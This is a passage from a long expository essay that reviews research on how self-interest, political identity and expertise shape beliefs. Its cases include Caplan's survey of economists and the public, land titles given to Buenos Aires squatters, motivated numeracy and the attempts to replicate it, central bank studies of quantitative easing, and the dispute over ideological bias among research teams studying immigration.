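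Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, also define self-interest more broadly than most researchers do. They include a member of a religious minority who opposes religious discrimination, and a young person who wants abortion to stay legal in case they need one. They argue that other researchers had "defined out" such effects by counting only narrow material gains and treating group interests as separate.

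Part of the dispute is about whether to adjust for ideology when measuring the effects of self-interest. Suppose 70% of high earners and 50% of low earners oppose a tax rise, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5 when researchers compare people with the same ideology. If high incomes make people conservative, the full 20 points reflect self-interest, and adjusting for ideology hides most of it. If people's upbringing makes them both conservative and rich, 5 points is closer to the truth. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, Caplan wanted to see the self-interest effects shrink by less than 25% after such an adjustment. Weeden and Kurzban reply that income, religion and similar traits are more plausible causes of opinions than ideology is. A survey taken at a single time can't settle the disagreement.

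Weeden and Kurzban say that their data are almost entirely about policy opinions, so even if they are right about those, people's factual beliefs could be unbiased. But the two are connected, because people often need to know some facts to work out their interests. In a critique on Econlib (2015), Caplan points out that whether a higher income tax would benefit someone depends on how workers and employers would respond to it, which is hard to measure. A cashier who opposes a higher minimum wage may be putting principle above self-interest, or may expect to lose their job if it passes. Caplan also objects that Weeden and Kurzban treat education as a sign of people's interests, when educated people may simply understand the policies better.

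### Whether economists disagree with the public because they are better off

Caplan's theory that voters are rationally irrational requires their errors to tend in the same direction. The main evidence that they do is a 1996 survey by the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University, in which interviewers asked the same 37 questions of 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates. For 18 of the questions, respondents said whether something was a major reason, a minor reason or no reason why the economy wasn't doing better. Scored 2, 1 and 0, these answers averaged 1.52 among the public and 0.15 among the economists for spending on foreign aid, and 1.59 and 0.47 for companies sending jobs overseas.

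An obvious objection is that the economists were relaxed because they were personally secure. They were richer than the public, worried less about losing their jobs, and were much more likely to say that their incomes had outpaced the cost of living. A tenured professor has little to fear from imports and may have a personal reason to believe that imports harm nobody.

Caplan tested whether financial comfort explains economists' views by checking whether non-economists with similar finances share them. Suppose the public averages 1.5 on a question, economists average 0.7, and economists are three steps higher on the income scale. If each step lowers the answers of otherwise similar people by 0.05, income explains 0.15 of the 0.8 gap, and the other 0.65 needs another explanation. Caplan did this for several characteristics at once, using a statistical model for answers in a few ordered categories.

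According to Econlib (2007), adjusting for income, job security, income growth, race and gender reduced the gap in beliefs between economists and the public by less than 20%. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002) found that political ideology and party loyalty don't explain the gap either. Economists were about as likely to agree with liberals as with conservatives.

*What Makes People Think like Economists?* (Caplan 2001) found that income made a clear difference on only four questions, and on three of those richer people agreed with economists less. But people with job security, rising incomes or more education agreed with economists more, as did men. The table shows the model's predictions for one question, with every other characteristic held at the public's average.

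| Person | Chance of calling high taxes a major economic problem |
|---|---|
| Average member of the public | 61.9% |
| The same, with no worry about losing a job | 58.0% |
| The same, with income that has outpaced prices | 53.5% |
| The same, with postgraduate education | 44.3% |
| The same, but an economist | 40.3% |

Two findings are hard to explain by self-interest. People whose incomes had grown were less likely to complain about high taxes, though they presumably had more to lose from them. People with insecure jobs were less likely to attribute a rise in petrol prices to supply and demand, and more likely to blame the oil companies, though they gain nothing from that belief. Worried people may just take a gloomier view of both their own prospects and the economy, in which case their answers about job security partly reflect mood.

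The same survey offers weak evidence of wishful thinking among the public. Respondents predicted whether the next generation's standard of living would be lower (0), similar (1) or higher (2), and the public averaged 1.05. Parents with children under 30 also predicted how their own children's standard of living would compare with theirs, and they averaged 1.30. Economists gave almost the same answer to both questions. The comparison is loose because people without children under 30 didn't answer the second question, but the public's higher average on that question is what one would expect if parents' hopes affected their forecasts.

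Caplan's adjustment depends on the model's assumptions about how income affects beliefs, because few people in the survey had an economist's income without being an economist. On a nine-step income scale, the economists averaged between the top two steps, which began at $75,000, while the average member of the public was on the fifth, between $30,000 and $40,000. All the economists also had the highest level of education, so the last row of the table describes an economist with average schooling, although the survey included none. The adjustment also covers only interests that the interviewers asked about. It doesn't account for, say, an economist's interest in protecting a reputation built on defending free trade.

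Caplan attributes most of the remaining gap to economists' greater knowledge and calls the public's errors biases. Overcoming Bias' *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* argues that "correlated errors" is a better term if people make them mainly because they don't know any economics. A post on Econlib discusses the economist Daniel Klein's criticism that Caplan treats only the public's disagreement with economists as a bias, even though he disagrees with the average economist too. The survey is good evidence that economists' personal finances don't explain most of their unusual views, but it can't show that those views are correct. It also didn't ask how sure people were, so it can't show how well calibrated they were.

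### Squatters who became owners

People's circumstances and beliefs can be correlated even if neither money nor security changes what anyone thinks. Someone who believes that effort is rewarded may work harder and end up owning more property. To find out whether property changes beliefs, researchers need to study people who acquired it for reasons unrelated to their views.

Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, found such a case on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. In 1981, about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland that they thought belonged to the state. It was in fact 13 tracts with different private owners. In 1984, the provincial congress passed a law to buy out the owners and give the land to the families. Eight owners accepted the compensation, so the families on their land could get legal titles. Five went to court, and four of those cases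 were still unresolved two decades later.

Neighbours who had arrived together and lived in similar conditions therefore got a title or didn't because of decisions by people they had never met. When they chose their plots, they couldn't have known which owners would sue. The two groups were similar in age, education, parents' education and distance from a nearby creek, although the families without titles had slightly larger plots. Comparing these groups is much closer to a randomized experiment than comparing owners with tenants would be.

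Some families didn't get titles they were eligible for, because they had moved away or hadn't completed the paperwork. Families who complete paperwork may differ from those who don't, so Di Tella and colleagues based their estimates on whose land had become available rather than on who had received a title. In 2003, they surveyed households in the settlement, focusing on 313 that had arrived before the owners made their decisions. They also commissioned a survey of the general population of Buenos Aires. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each belief.

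| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can succeed on their own, without a large group | 32 | 44 | 44 |
| Money is important for happiness | 49 | 67 | 67 |
| People who work hard end up better off | 74 | 78 | 73 |
| Other people can be trusted | 30 | 41 | 48 |

In *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), Di Tella and colleagues found that land titles clearly changed three of the four beliefs they studied, and that the new owners' answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of the general population. The effect was about the same after they adjusted for income, education and house size.

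The study shows that ownership changed what people said they believed, but not why. One explanation is that owners may want to believe in a system that now benefits them, and people without property may prefer to think that money doesn't buy happiness. The other is that both groups could be drawing sensible conclusions from experience. A family with a title has seen the authorities keep a promise, which is a reason to trust people, while a family still waiting after 20 years has seen them fail to keep it and may still need its neighbours' support to keep its home.

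The belief that hard work pays was the only one that titles didn't clearly change. The new owners had been lucky, and people who want to feel that they deserve their luck have a reason to believe that effort pays. But about three-quarters of the squatters without titles already believed it, as did the general population, so there may have been little room for the belief to rise.

The study can't show whether ownership made people's beliefs more accurate, because none of the four beliefs has a known correct answer and the one about money is partly a value judgment.

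### Coal jobs and beliefs about climate change

Climate change provides a clearer standard for judging beliefs, because scientists overwhelmingly agree that it is happening and that people are causing it. People whose livelihoods depend on fossil fuels benefit if climate change is harmless (an outcome stake) and if voters think it is harmless (an advocacy stake). In *Facing the Hard Truth*, Campa and Szucs (2026) studied what happens to local beliefs when those livelihoods disappear.

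Campa and Szucs identified 84 American counties that had more than 300 coal-mining jobs in 2012. By 2020, 48 of them had lost at least half of those jobs, largely because of rising mining costs, environmental rules and competition from gas and renewable energy. Respondents to a national election survey picked one of five statements about climate change. Campa and Szucs counted respondents as believers if they said that climate change was an established and serious problem needing immediate action, or that there was enough evidence for some action.

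In 2012, about half of the respondents in each group of counties were believers. By 2022, belief had risen by 9 to 13 percentage points more in the counties with mass layoffs, depending on which other differences Campa and Szucs adjusted for. With 1,547 respondents, their five estimates are imprecise, and two could have been due to chance.

Losing a major employer changes a county in many ways, so Campa and Szucs also looked at mass layoffs in manufacturing, which had almost no effect on climate beliefs. Coal layoffs raised belief by 7 to 11 points more than manufacturing layoffs did, a difference that was statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Coal layoffs had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on opinions about abortion and gun control, which counts against a general move to the left. The make-up of the population changed in much the same way in both groups of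 counties, which makes it less likely that the result came from sceptics moving away to find work.

Campa and Szucs attribute the change to self-image. In their account, people find it hard to think well of themselves while believing that their work harms the world, and they can accept the evidence once the jobs are gone. However, few respondents can have been miners, since miners made up only about 1.2% of a county's population on average at the 300-job cutoff, though many more people had relatives in the industry or businesses that relied on it. Some residents may also have kept quiet about their views while their neighbours depended on coal.

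A more serious problem is that the survey's five statements combine belief with policy. One, for example, is that concern is exaggerated and no action is necessary. A shopkeeper who always thought the climate was changing might have opposed action when that action threatened the mine, then supported it after the mine closed. The survey would record a change in belief, although only the shopkeeper's opinion about policy had changed.

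Even taken at face value, the effect of coal is much smaller than the differences between parties.

| Comparison | Difference in belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Coal counties and similar counties elsewhere, 2012 | 6 |
| Extra rise in coal counties with mass layoffs, 2012–22 | 9 to 13 |
| Republicans and everyone else in coal counties, 2012 | 22 |
| Republicans and everyone else in coal counties, 2022 | 44 |

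These figures aren't fully comparable. The layoffs were outside people's control and probably caused the change in belief, whereas people choose their party, sometimes because of what they already believe. But the party difference doubled in ten years within the same coal counties, and it is hard to think of a change in Republicans' personal finances that could explain this.

The wording about policy doesn't explain the party difference either. The Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) found that 94% of Democrats but only 52% of Republicans said there was solid evidence that temperatures on Earth are rising. The question mentioned neither causes nor policy. Some of those Republicans may have been giving the answer that favored their party, as partisans do on economic questions when they aren't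 paid for correct answers. The residents of coal counties weren't paid for correct answers either, so their survey responses can't show how many changed their minds and how many changed only what they were willing to say.

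## Experiments on whether knowledge protects against bias

Knowledge could reduce bias or increase it. If Kunda is right, people accept a conclusion they want only when they can build a respectable case for it. Someone who knows a lot should notice sooner when a case is weak, which limits what they can persuade themselves of. But they also know more arguments and are better at finding faults in studies they dislike, so they may be able to defend almost anything.

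*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two explanations for why people disagree about issues such as climate change and gun control. The first, the science comprehension thesis, is that people understand too little science, so better understanding should bring them together. Kahan and his colleagues favour the second, identity-protective cognition, in which people adopt the beliefs of their groups. Like Caplan's voter, a citizen who is wrong about climate change affects neither policy nor their own risk. But a citizen who disagrees with friends and neighbours may lose their trust, and perhaps even work. People who reason well have as much to lose as anyone else, and are better at finding evidence for what their group believes.

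Kahan and colleagues don't expect this to happen with most facts. Americans don't split into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and under the theory, people who understand more science may hold more accurate beliefs on such questions.

### Science literacy and climate change

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) compared Americans' views of the risks of climate change with their scientific knowledge and numeracy, which is skill and care in reasoning with numbers. People who value hierarchy and individualism tend to worry less about environmental risks than people who value equality and community, and the gap over climate change was widest among those with the most scientific knowledge and numeracy. If ignorance explained why many people weren't worried, those with the highest scores should have been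 the most concerned, not the most divided.

Averaging the groups together can hide this pattern. Suppose that people with low scores rate the danger at 5 out of 10 in one group and 6 in the other, while people with high scores rate it at 3 and 8. The average is 5.5 at both levels of knowledge, although the gap between the groups grows from one point to five.

The survey can't show that knowledge caused the division. People who care most about climate politics may read more science, and the two groups may have started with different priors and trusted different sources. Judging how serious a risk is involves values as well as facts. In later research, Kahan found that people with opposing values largely agreed about what climate scientists know. Some of the division may therefore come from people expressing group loyalty when asked for their own view.

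### Skin cream and gun control

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested whether reasoning skill itself widens disagreement, using a problem whose right answer they could reverse. They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and a table of results from an invented study. Some participants read that the study tested a new cream for skin rashes, and others that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. The numbers were the same for both subjects, and *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports them.

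| | First outcome | Second outcome | Share with first outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream, or banned handguns | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Suppose the first outcome is that the rash got better and the second that it got worse. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 (75%) improved. Of the 128 who didn't, 107 (84%) improved, so people who used the cream were less likely to get better.

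Most people compare only two of the numbers. They may notice that more cream users got better than got worse (223 against 75), or that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107). The researchers chose the numbers so that both comparisons would misleadingly make the cream look effective. They could reverse the right answer by swapping the labels on the two outcomes, without changing any numbers.

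| First outcome | What the shortcuts suggest | What the full table shows | Whose politics the right answer suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash got better | The cream works | Cream users did worse | Nobody's |
| Rash got worse | The cream does harm | Cream users did better | Nobody's |
| Crime fell | Bans reduce crime | Cities with bans did worse | Conservatives' |
| Crime rose | Bans increase crime | Cities with bans did better | Liberals' |

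Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Among the most numerate tenth, about 75% got the skin-cream versions right, but only 57% got the gun-control versions right.

Politics made no clear difference to how people read the skin-cream results. People were more likely to read the gun-control results correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated this gap at 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points among those who had answered seven. The next table shows how many points more likely the more numerate people were to read the gun-control results correctly.

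| | Right answer suits their politics | Right answer conflicts with their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |

Kahan and colleagues argue that numerate people used their skill selectively. In their view, numerate people accepted the wrong answer a shortcut gave them if they liked it, but if they disliked it, they kept working until they found the right one, which less numerate people often couldn't do.

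Even if this explanation is right, numeracy did not make people less accurate. The four figures in the last table average about 17 points, so the more numerate people did better overall, but their mistakes leaned more towards their own side. Participants chose between two answers and did not give probabilities, so the experiment shows bias rather than calibration.

The estimate of how much numeracy widened the gap was also imprecise. It was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true increase could have been as small as 4 points. Only about a tenth of the participants answered seven or more numeracy questions correctly. If half of them saw a gun-control version, the gun-control results for highly numerate people depend on only about 55 participants.

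### Attempts to repeat the result

The finding that clever people are more biased became well known, but other researchers struggled to reproduce it. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's views affected how they read the data, but did not find that numeracy increased this effect. They also found that when people had to consider competing readings of the numbers before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose a correct reading that contradicted their beliefs. Listing the weaknesses in one's own case had a similar benefit in the Texas lawsuit experiment.

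*Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project website, questioned whether that study was a convincing replication. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters argued that other researchers may have missed the effect because they used small samples of whoever was available instead of samples that represented the American public.

By 2023, the replication record was mostly negative. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. It counts *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues call the same replication unsuccessful, although three of them had worked on it.

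Stagnaro and colleagues then ran a test to address Kahan and Peters's objection. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original experiment, from a panel that represents the American public. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw the original numbers with labels for one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

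Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics. The same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the right answer suited their politics and by 11.0 points when it did not. In the original experiment, nearly all of the benefit of numeracy appeared when the right answer suited them.

The gun-control results even leaned against the original finding. The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and only 2 points among the rest. The tax results leaned towards the original finding. Both patterns could have been due to chance, since fewer than 500 people saw each topic.

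Stagnaro and colleagues found that numeracy didn't change how much people relied on their prior beliefs about each policy, just as it didn't change the effect of their politics. People were 6.1 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their prior beliefs, on top of the effect of politics. Accounting for these beliefs reduced the gap due to politics only slightly, to 8.1 points.

Yu and Opfer found more mixed results among 1,000 online workers. Numeracy didn't increase bias when they classified participants by political identity, but it did when they classified them by their prior views on gun control. The second finding is less convincing because Yu and Opfer wrote their analysis plan only after collecting and analysing data from 429 people.

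They also showed people the same numbers as shaded lines of equal length, so that participants could compare proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with the table. The lines helped about as much when the answer suited people's politics as when it didn't, so they seem to have made the problem easier without reducing bias.

Experiments on other subjects add little support for the original claim. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire and colleagues, 2022), 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read similar data about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and a disputed drug. The two parties were about equally accurate, so there was no partisan bias for numeracy to increase. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) reports that numerate people were better at distinguishing the results of two invented studies. It was unclear whether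 numeracy changed how far people leaned towards their own views.

Some people who appear to misread the data may also be answering insincerely. Khanna and Sood (2018) gave people a similar problem, paid some of them for correct answers, and found that some unpaid people had worked out the unwelcome result but reported the one they preferred. People also showed little bias when recalling the numbers.

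But paying people to report unwelcome results accurately also made them more biased when they judged whether the study was credible. A gun-rights supporter could therefore read the table correctly, collect the payment, and still dismiss the study. Most of the replications would count that person as unbiased because they measured only whether people read the table correctly. Reasoning skill might matter more when people look for reasons to distrust a study, since that requires more than comparing two percentages.

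The best evidence supports only part of the original claim. People read political data more accurately when the results suit them, at least on some subjects, but the largest test found no sign that reasoning skill worsens or removes this bias. Numerate people were more accurate about both welcome and unwelcome results, but the gap between the two was about the same as for less numerate people.

This weakens the case that people with more scientific knowledge are more divided on climate change because they use their reasoning skills to defend their side. It doesn't overturn the earlier survey, which found that they are more divided, because the division could have other causes.

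### Judges, lawyers and law students

Professional training might protect people from bias even if general reasoning skill doesn't. The Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity* describes the worry that people see intimidation in protesters whose message offends them. The earlier evidence for this came from ordinary citizens acting as jurors, so judges might have behaved differently.

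*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public on legal problems. The laws were ambiguous, and the researchers varied details that would matter to participants because of their values but shouldn't have changed how they read the law. In one problem, participants had to decide whether an officer had illegally disclosed information by alerting a family-counselling centre. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other.

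When the centre supported abortion rights, members of the public with opposing values gave almost the same answers. Among egalitarian individualists, 52% said the officer had broken the law, compared with 53% of hierarchical communitarians. When the centre opposed abortion, the groups' answers differed more, and 60% of egalitarian individualists said the officer had broken the law. The public divided more sharply on another problem.

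Judges' and lawyers' values had no detectable effect on their answers to the legal problems. Law students were nearly as biased as the public. Yet the judges' values divided them over climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, as the public's did.

Kahan and colleagues propose that professional training and experience protect people from this kind of bias, but only in the kind of judgment they trained for. For judges, the relevant skill is what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained ability to recognise what kind of case they face and which facts matter. A judge with this skill would see an ambiguous law about disclosure where other people might see a dispute about abortion. The same judge has no such training in climate science, so would respond to it much as anyone else would.

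The study supports this proposal only modestly. Lawyers differ from law students in more than experience, because some students never practise law. People who let their politics affect their legal reasoning may also be less likely to become judges. If the judges were split evenly, only about 125 of them saw each version of a problem, so the study could have missed a small bias.

The researchers also changed the task when they changed the subject. In the legal problems, which were new to them, the judges had to apply a law to a set of facts. On climate change and marijuana, they gave opinions that they had probably held for years. A judge might reason fairly about a new study of gun control and still have a strong opinion about guns. Giving judges the table about handgun bans would have tested the proposal more directly, because they would have had to reason about unfamiliar evidence outside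 the law.

The legal problems also had no agreed right answers, so the results show that judges with different values gave similar answers, but not whether those answers were accurate. The judges had nothing personal to gain from either answer. Stark and Milyavsky note that lawyers tend to favour their own side when they represent a client, so the training that kept politics out of their answers in Kahan and colleagues' study evidently doesn't protect them from this bias.

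### Three meanings of expertise

People use "expertise" to mean three things that don't always occur together. General reasoning skill helps someone draw the right conclusion from unfamiliar evidence. Subject knowledge is what someone has learned about the question itself. Practice with feedback means making many judgments of the same kind and finding out which were wrong.

| Study | What it measured | Effect on bias or disagreement |
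|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues (2012) | Reasoning skill and general scientific knowledge | More disagreement among people with more of both |
| Kahan and colleagues (2017) | Reasoning skill | More bias among highly numerate people |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | Reasoning skill | No clear difference |
| Kahan and colleagues (2016) | Legal knowledge and practice together | No detectable bias among judges and lawyers on legal problems |

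None of these studies measured how much people knew about the disputed question. Someone can know that electrons are smaller than atoms without knowing anything about climate models. Knowing the research on gun control wouldn't have helped anyone read the table about handgun bans, because the study was invented. It might have hurt, if people answered from what they had read elsewhere instead of from the table.

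The judges had both legal knowledge and practice, so the study can't show which mattered. The law students had some legal knowledge but little practice, which suggests that knowledge alone isn't enough. But the students also knew less law than the judges.

The kind of feedback also matters. Judges learn from colleagues and higher courts whether other lawyers accept their reasoning. This helps keep politics out of legal decisions, but it is weak evidence of whether a factual claim is true. University debaters get similar feedback from adjudicators, and even experienced debaters stayed biased about the strength of their side's case. The mortgage managers knew their subject but had no experience of a nationwide crash.

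An economist who has studied the minimum wage for thirty years probably reasons well and knows the subject, but has had little feedback that exposes factual mistakes.

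## Research findings and advisory votes by experts with an interest

An economist who studies a policy may work for the institution that runs it, and a doctor who advises on a new drug may take money from its maker. Researchers have compared the conclusions of such experts with those of colleagues without those ties. This evidence comes from real papers and committee votes, but it shows only what experts reported, which may differ from what they believed.

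### Central banks that study their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large quantities of bonds to stimulate the economy, a policy called quantitative easing. They also produced much of the research on whether it worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková et al., 2021) compared 54 papers on the policy's effects in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. The average estimated peak increase in economic output was 1.75% in papers with central bank authors and 1.00% in papers by academics alone. For the price level, the averages were 1.79% and 0.54%. All the central bank papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers.

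Central bankers estimated larger effects than academics did, even after adjusting for programme size. For bond purchases worth 1% of a country's GDP, the average estimated rise in output was 0.28% in central bank papers and 0.11% in academic ones. The gap was much the same when Fabo and colleagues looked only at published papers.

They then checked whether larger estimates went with better careers by tracing the job titles of 27 central bank authors and ranking the titles on a six-point scale. Authors whose estimated effect on output was one standard deviation larger later rose about half a rank more, which is half the distance from economist to senior economist. This evidence is weak because there are only 33 cases, and several authors appear more than once. The pattern also disappears when the analysis includes people with no recorded job change within five years, and estimates of inflation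 show no such pattern.

The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly criticised bond buying, which allows another test. If researchers adapt their findings to their managers' views, Bundesbank researchers should report smaller effects than academics do. Their estimates of the effect on output were 0.88 percentage points smaller than academics' estimates, while those from other euro area central banks were 0.44 points larger. But only two Bundesbank papers studied output, so the Bundesbank result could easily be a coincidence.

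Central bank managers have opportunities to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 21 said managers reviewed papers before publication at least sometimes, and nine said managers reviewed every paper. These reviews don't necessarily bias the findings, since many research directors see their job as helping staff write better papers.

### Whether a few extreme papers explain the gap

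Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected that the gap depends on a few extreme estimates. Fabo and colleagues had used ordinary regression, which squares each estimate's distance from the predicted value, so an estimate four times as far away counts 16 times as much. Suppose that five academic papers and four central bank papers all find that output rose by 1%, and a fifth central bank paper finds 6%. The average is then 1% for the academic papers and 2% for the central bank papers, although the typical paper in each group finds 1%.

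Weale and Wieladek therefore tried two other methods. Median regression compares typical estimates instead of averages, and robust regression gives extreme estimates little or no weight. The table shows how much larger, in percentage points, the peak effect was in papers written entirely by central bankers than in papers written entirely by academics. The adjusted figures account for the country studied, the number of authors and their experience.

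| Gap between central bankers and academics | Ordinary regression | Median regression | Robust regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Output, adjusted | 0.72 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Price level | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Price level, adjusted | 1.28 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

Three of the four gaps under ordinary regression were statistically significant at the 5% level. Of the eight gaps under the other methods, only the unadjusted median gap for the price level was significant. Central bankers used more positive language in their abstracts, with more adjectives such as "sizable" and "significant", and this finding held under every method.

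Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE*, replied that the extreme estimates are not mistakes, so there is no reason to give them less weight. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output all had central bank authors and appeared in respectable journals. None of the top ten was written only by academics. Fabo and colleagues also compared central bankers' estimates with academics' at 152 points across the range, from the smallest to the largest. The central bankers' estimates were higher at 151 of those points, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant. The comparisons also reuse the same few dozen papers, so they are much weaker evidence than 152 separate tests.

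The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The evidence is good that the papers most favourable to quantitative easing come from central banks, but weaker that a typical central bank paper is more favourable than a typical academic one. The most favourable papers matter because officials have cited them in speeches, and some have hundreds of academic citations. Weale and Wieladek wrote one of the five papers with the largest effects on output. They wrote it while working at the Bank of England and disclosed this in their critique. Fabo and Jančoková also work for central banks.

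### Why the gap doesn't show who is right

None of this shows which group is nearer the truth, because nobody can observe what output would have been without the bond purchases. If the true effect was 1.8%, the central bankers were about right and the academics' estimates were too low. Central bankers may understand the policy better, and Fabo and colleagues accept that people who believe in such policies may be more likely to join a central bank. Academics also have an incentive to exaggerate the effect, because journals prefer significant results, so the true effect could be smaller than either group's average.

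The papers contain some information about confidence, but not enough to measure calibration. Researchers usually call an effect significant if a 95% confidence interval around their estimate excludes zero. Some of these papers used a 68% interval, which is about half as wide and so excludes zero more easily. Papers by central bankers were about 20 percentage points less likely to use the 95% standard, though the evidence for this difference was fairly weak. If a paper states its standard clearly, people who read it closely won't be misled, but a politician who hears only that the effect was "significant" may become more confident than the evidence justifies.

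### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Central bankers and academics chose their own data and questions, which makes their results hard to compare. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) avoids this problem by using an experiment that Breznau had earlier run with other colleagues. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

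| Teams' view of immigration laws | Models finding that immigration significantly reduces support | Models finding that it significantly increases support |
|---|---|---|
| Should be tougher | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| Should be relaxed | 2.8% | 5.9% |

The two kinds of team had similar average estimates. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, the gap between the averages grew to the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

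About two-thirds of this gap came from combinations of five choices: whether to combine questions about different social programmes, whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals, how to allow for differences between countries and years, which countries to include, and whether to use the 2016 survey. Each option is defensible. But only teams that wanted tougher laws chose the combinations that tended to give the most negative estimates, and only teams that wanted relaxed laws chose those that gave the most positive ones.

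Breznau had concluded from an earlier analysis of the same experiment that researchers' characteristics didn't explain their results, but that analysis adjusted for the teams' choices of method. If political views affect results through those choices, the adjustment hides the effect, just as adjusting for ideology can hide the effect of self-interest on policy opinions.

Other participants also rated each team's methods without seeing its results. They gave moderate teams the highest scores and teams that wanted relaxed laws the lowest. This could mean that strong views lead to worse research, or just that reviewers prefer conventional methods.

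### The dispute over a coding error

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but argued that the link with ideology depends on a coding error. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the link appears only after adjusting for academic discipline, which compares each team with others in the same category. Four teams were alone in their categories, so the analysis effectively ignored their 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis about ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Only three of the 84 versions of the analysis they tried showed a clear effect, and those were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

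Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that their findings need no correction. For their original paper, they had run 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl, using data from the same experiment, found the effect in fewer than 4% of their analyses. Each pair decided for itself which analyses were reasonable.

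In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas also accuse Auspurg and Brüderl of rechecking more than ten studies and declaring every one unreliable. That record doesn't show that Auspurg and Brüderl are wrong about this study, because critics recheck studies they already doubt. Randomly chosen studies would be very unlikely to produce such a record. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports that 72% of the significant estimates survived in a check of 110 articles. If each study had a 72% chance of surviving, ten randomly chosen studies would all fail only about three times in a million.

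In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out that Borjas and Breznau marked results as significant at the 10% level in their paper and at the 20% level in their reply, when the usual standard is 5%. Readers replied that economists often mark the 10% level too. Gelman thinks the data are noisy. He also argues that an effect isn't zero just because it misses a threshold, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the teams were unbiased. Only nine of the 71 teams clearly wanted tougher laws, which is too few to settle the question. The experiment is much better evidence that reasonable choices of method can produce almost any answer than evidence about who makes which choices.

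### Political preferences and material stakes

Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, they have shown the effect of a political preference, not of a material stake. The researchers they studied weren't going to earn more or be promoted for finding that immigration reduces support for welfare. A central bank economist might earn more and be promoted for finding that quantitative easing works. Managers could remove that incentive by making promotion independent of results, but they have no way to remove a researcher's political views.

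People with different political preferences also tend to have different priors, which could explain some of the pattern. Borjas and Breznau tried to separate preferences from priors by adjusting for how strongly researchers believed the hypothesis beforehand, and their results hardly changed.

It isn't obvious which answer each side wants. A reader commenting on the blog post about the reanalysis pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare, while many left-wing academics hope for the opposite. The preferred answer is usually clearer when the stake is financial.

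### Who pays for drug trials

In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, of studies that compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results about whether a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the sponsored ones would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

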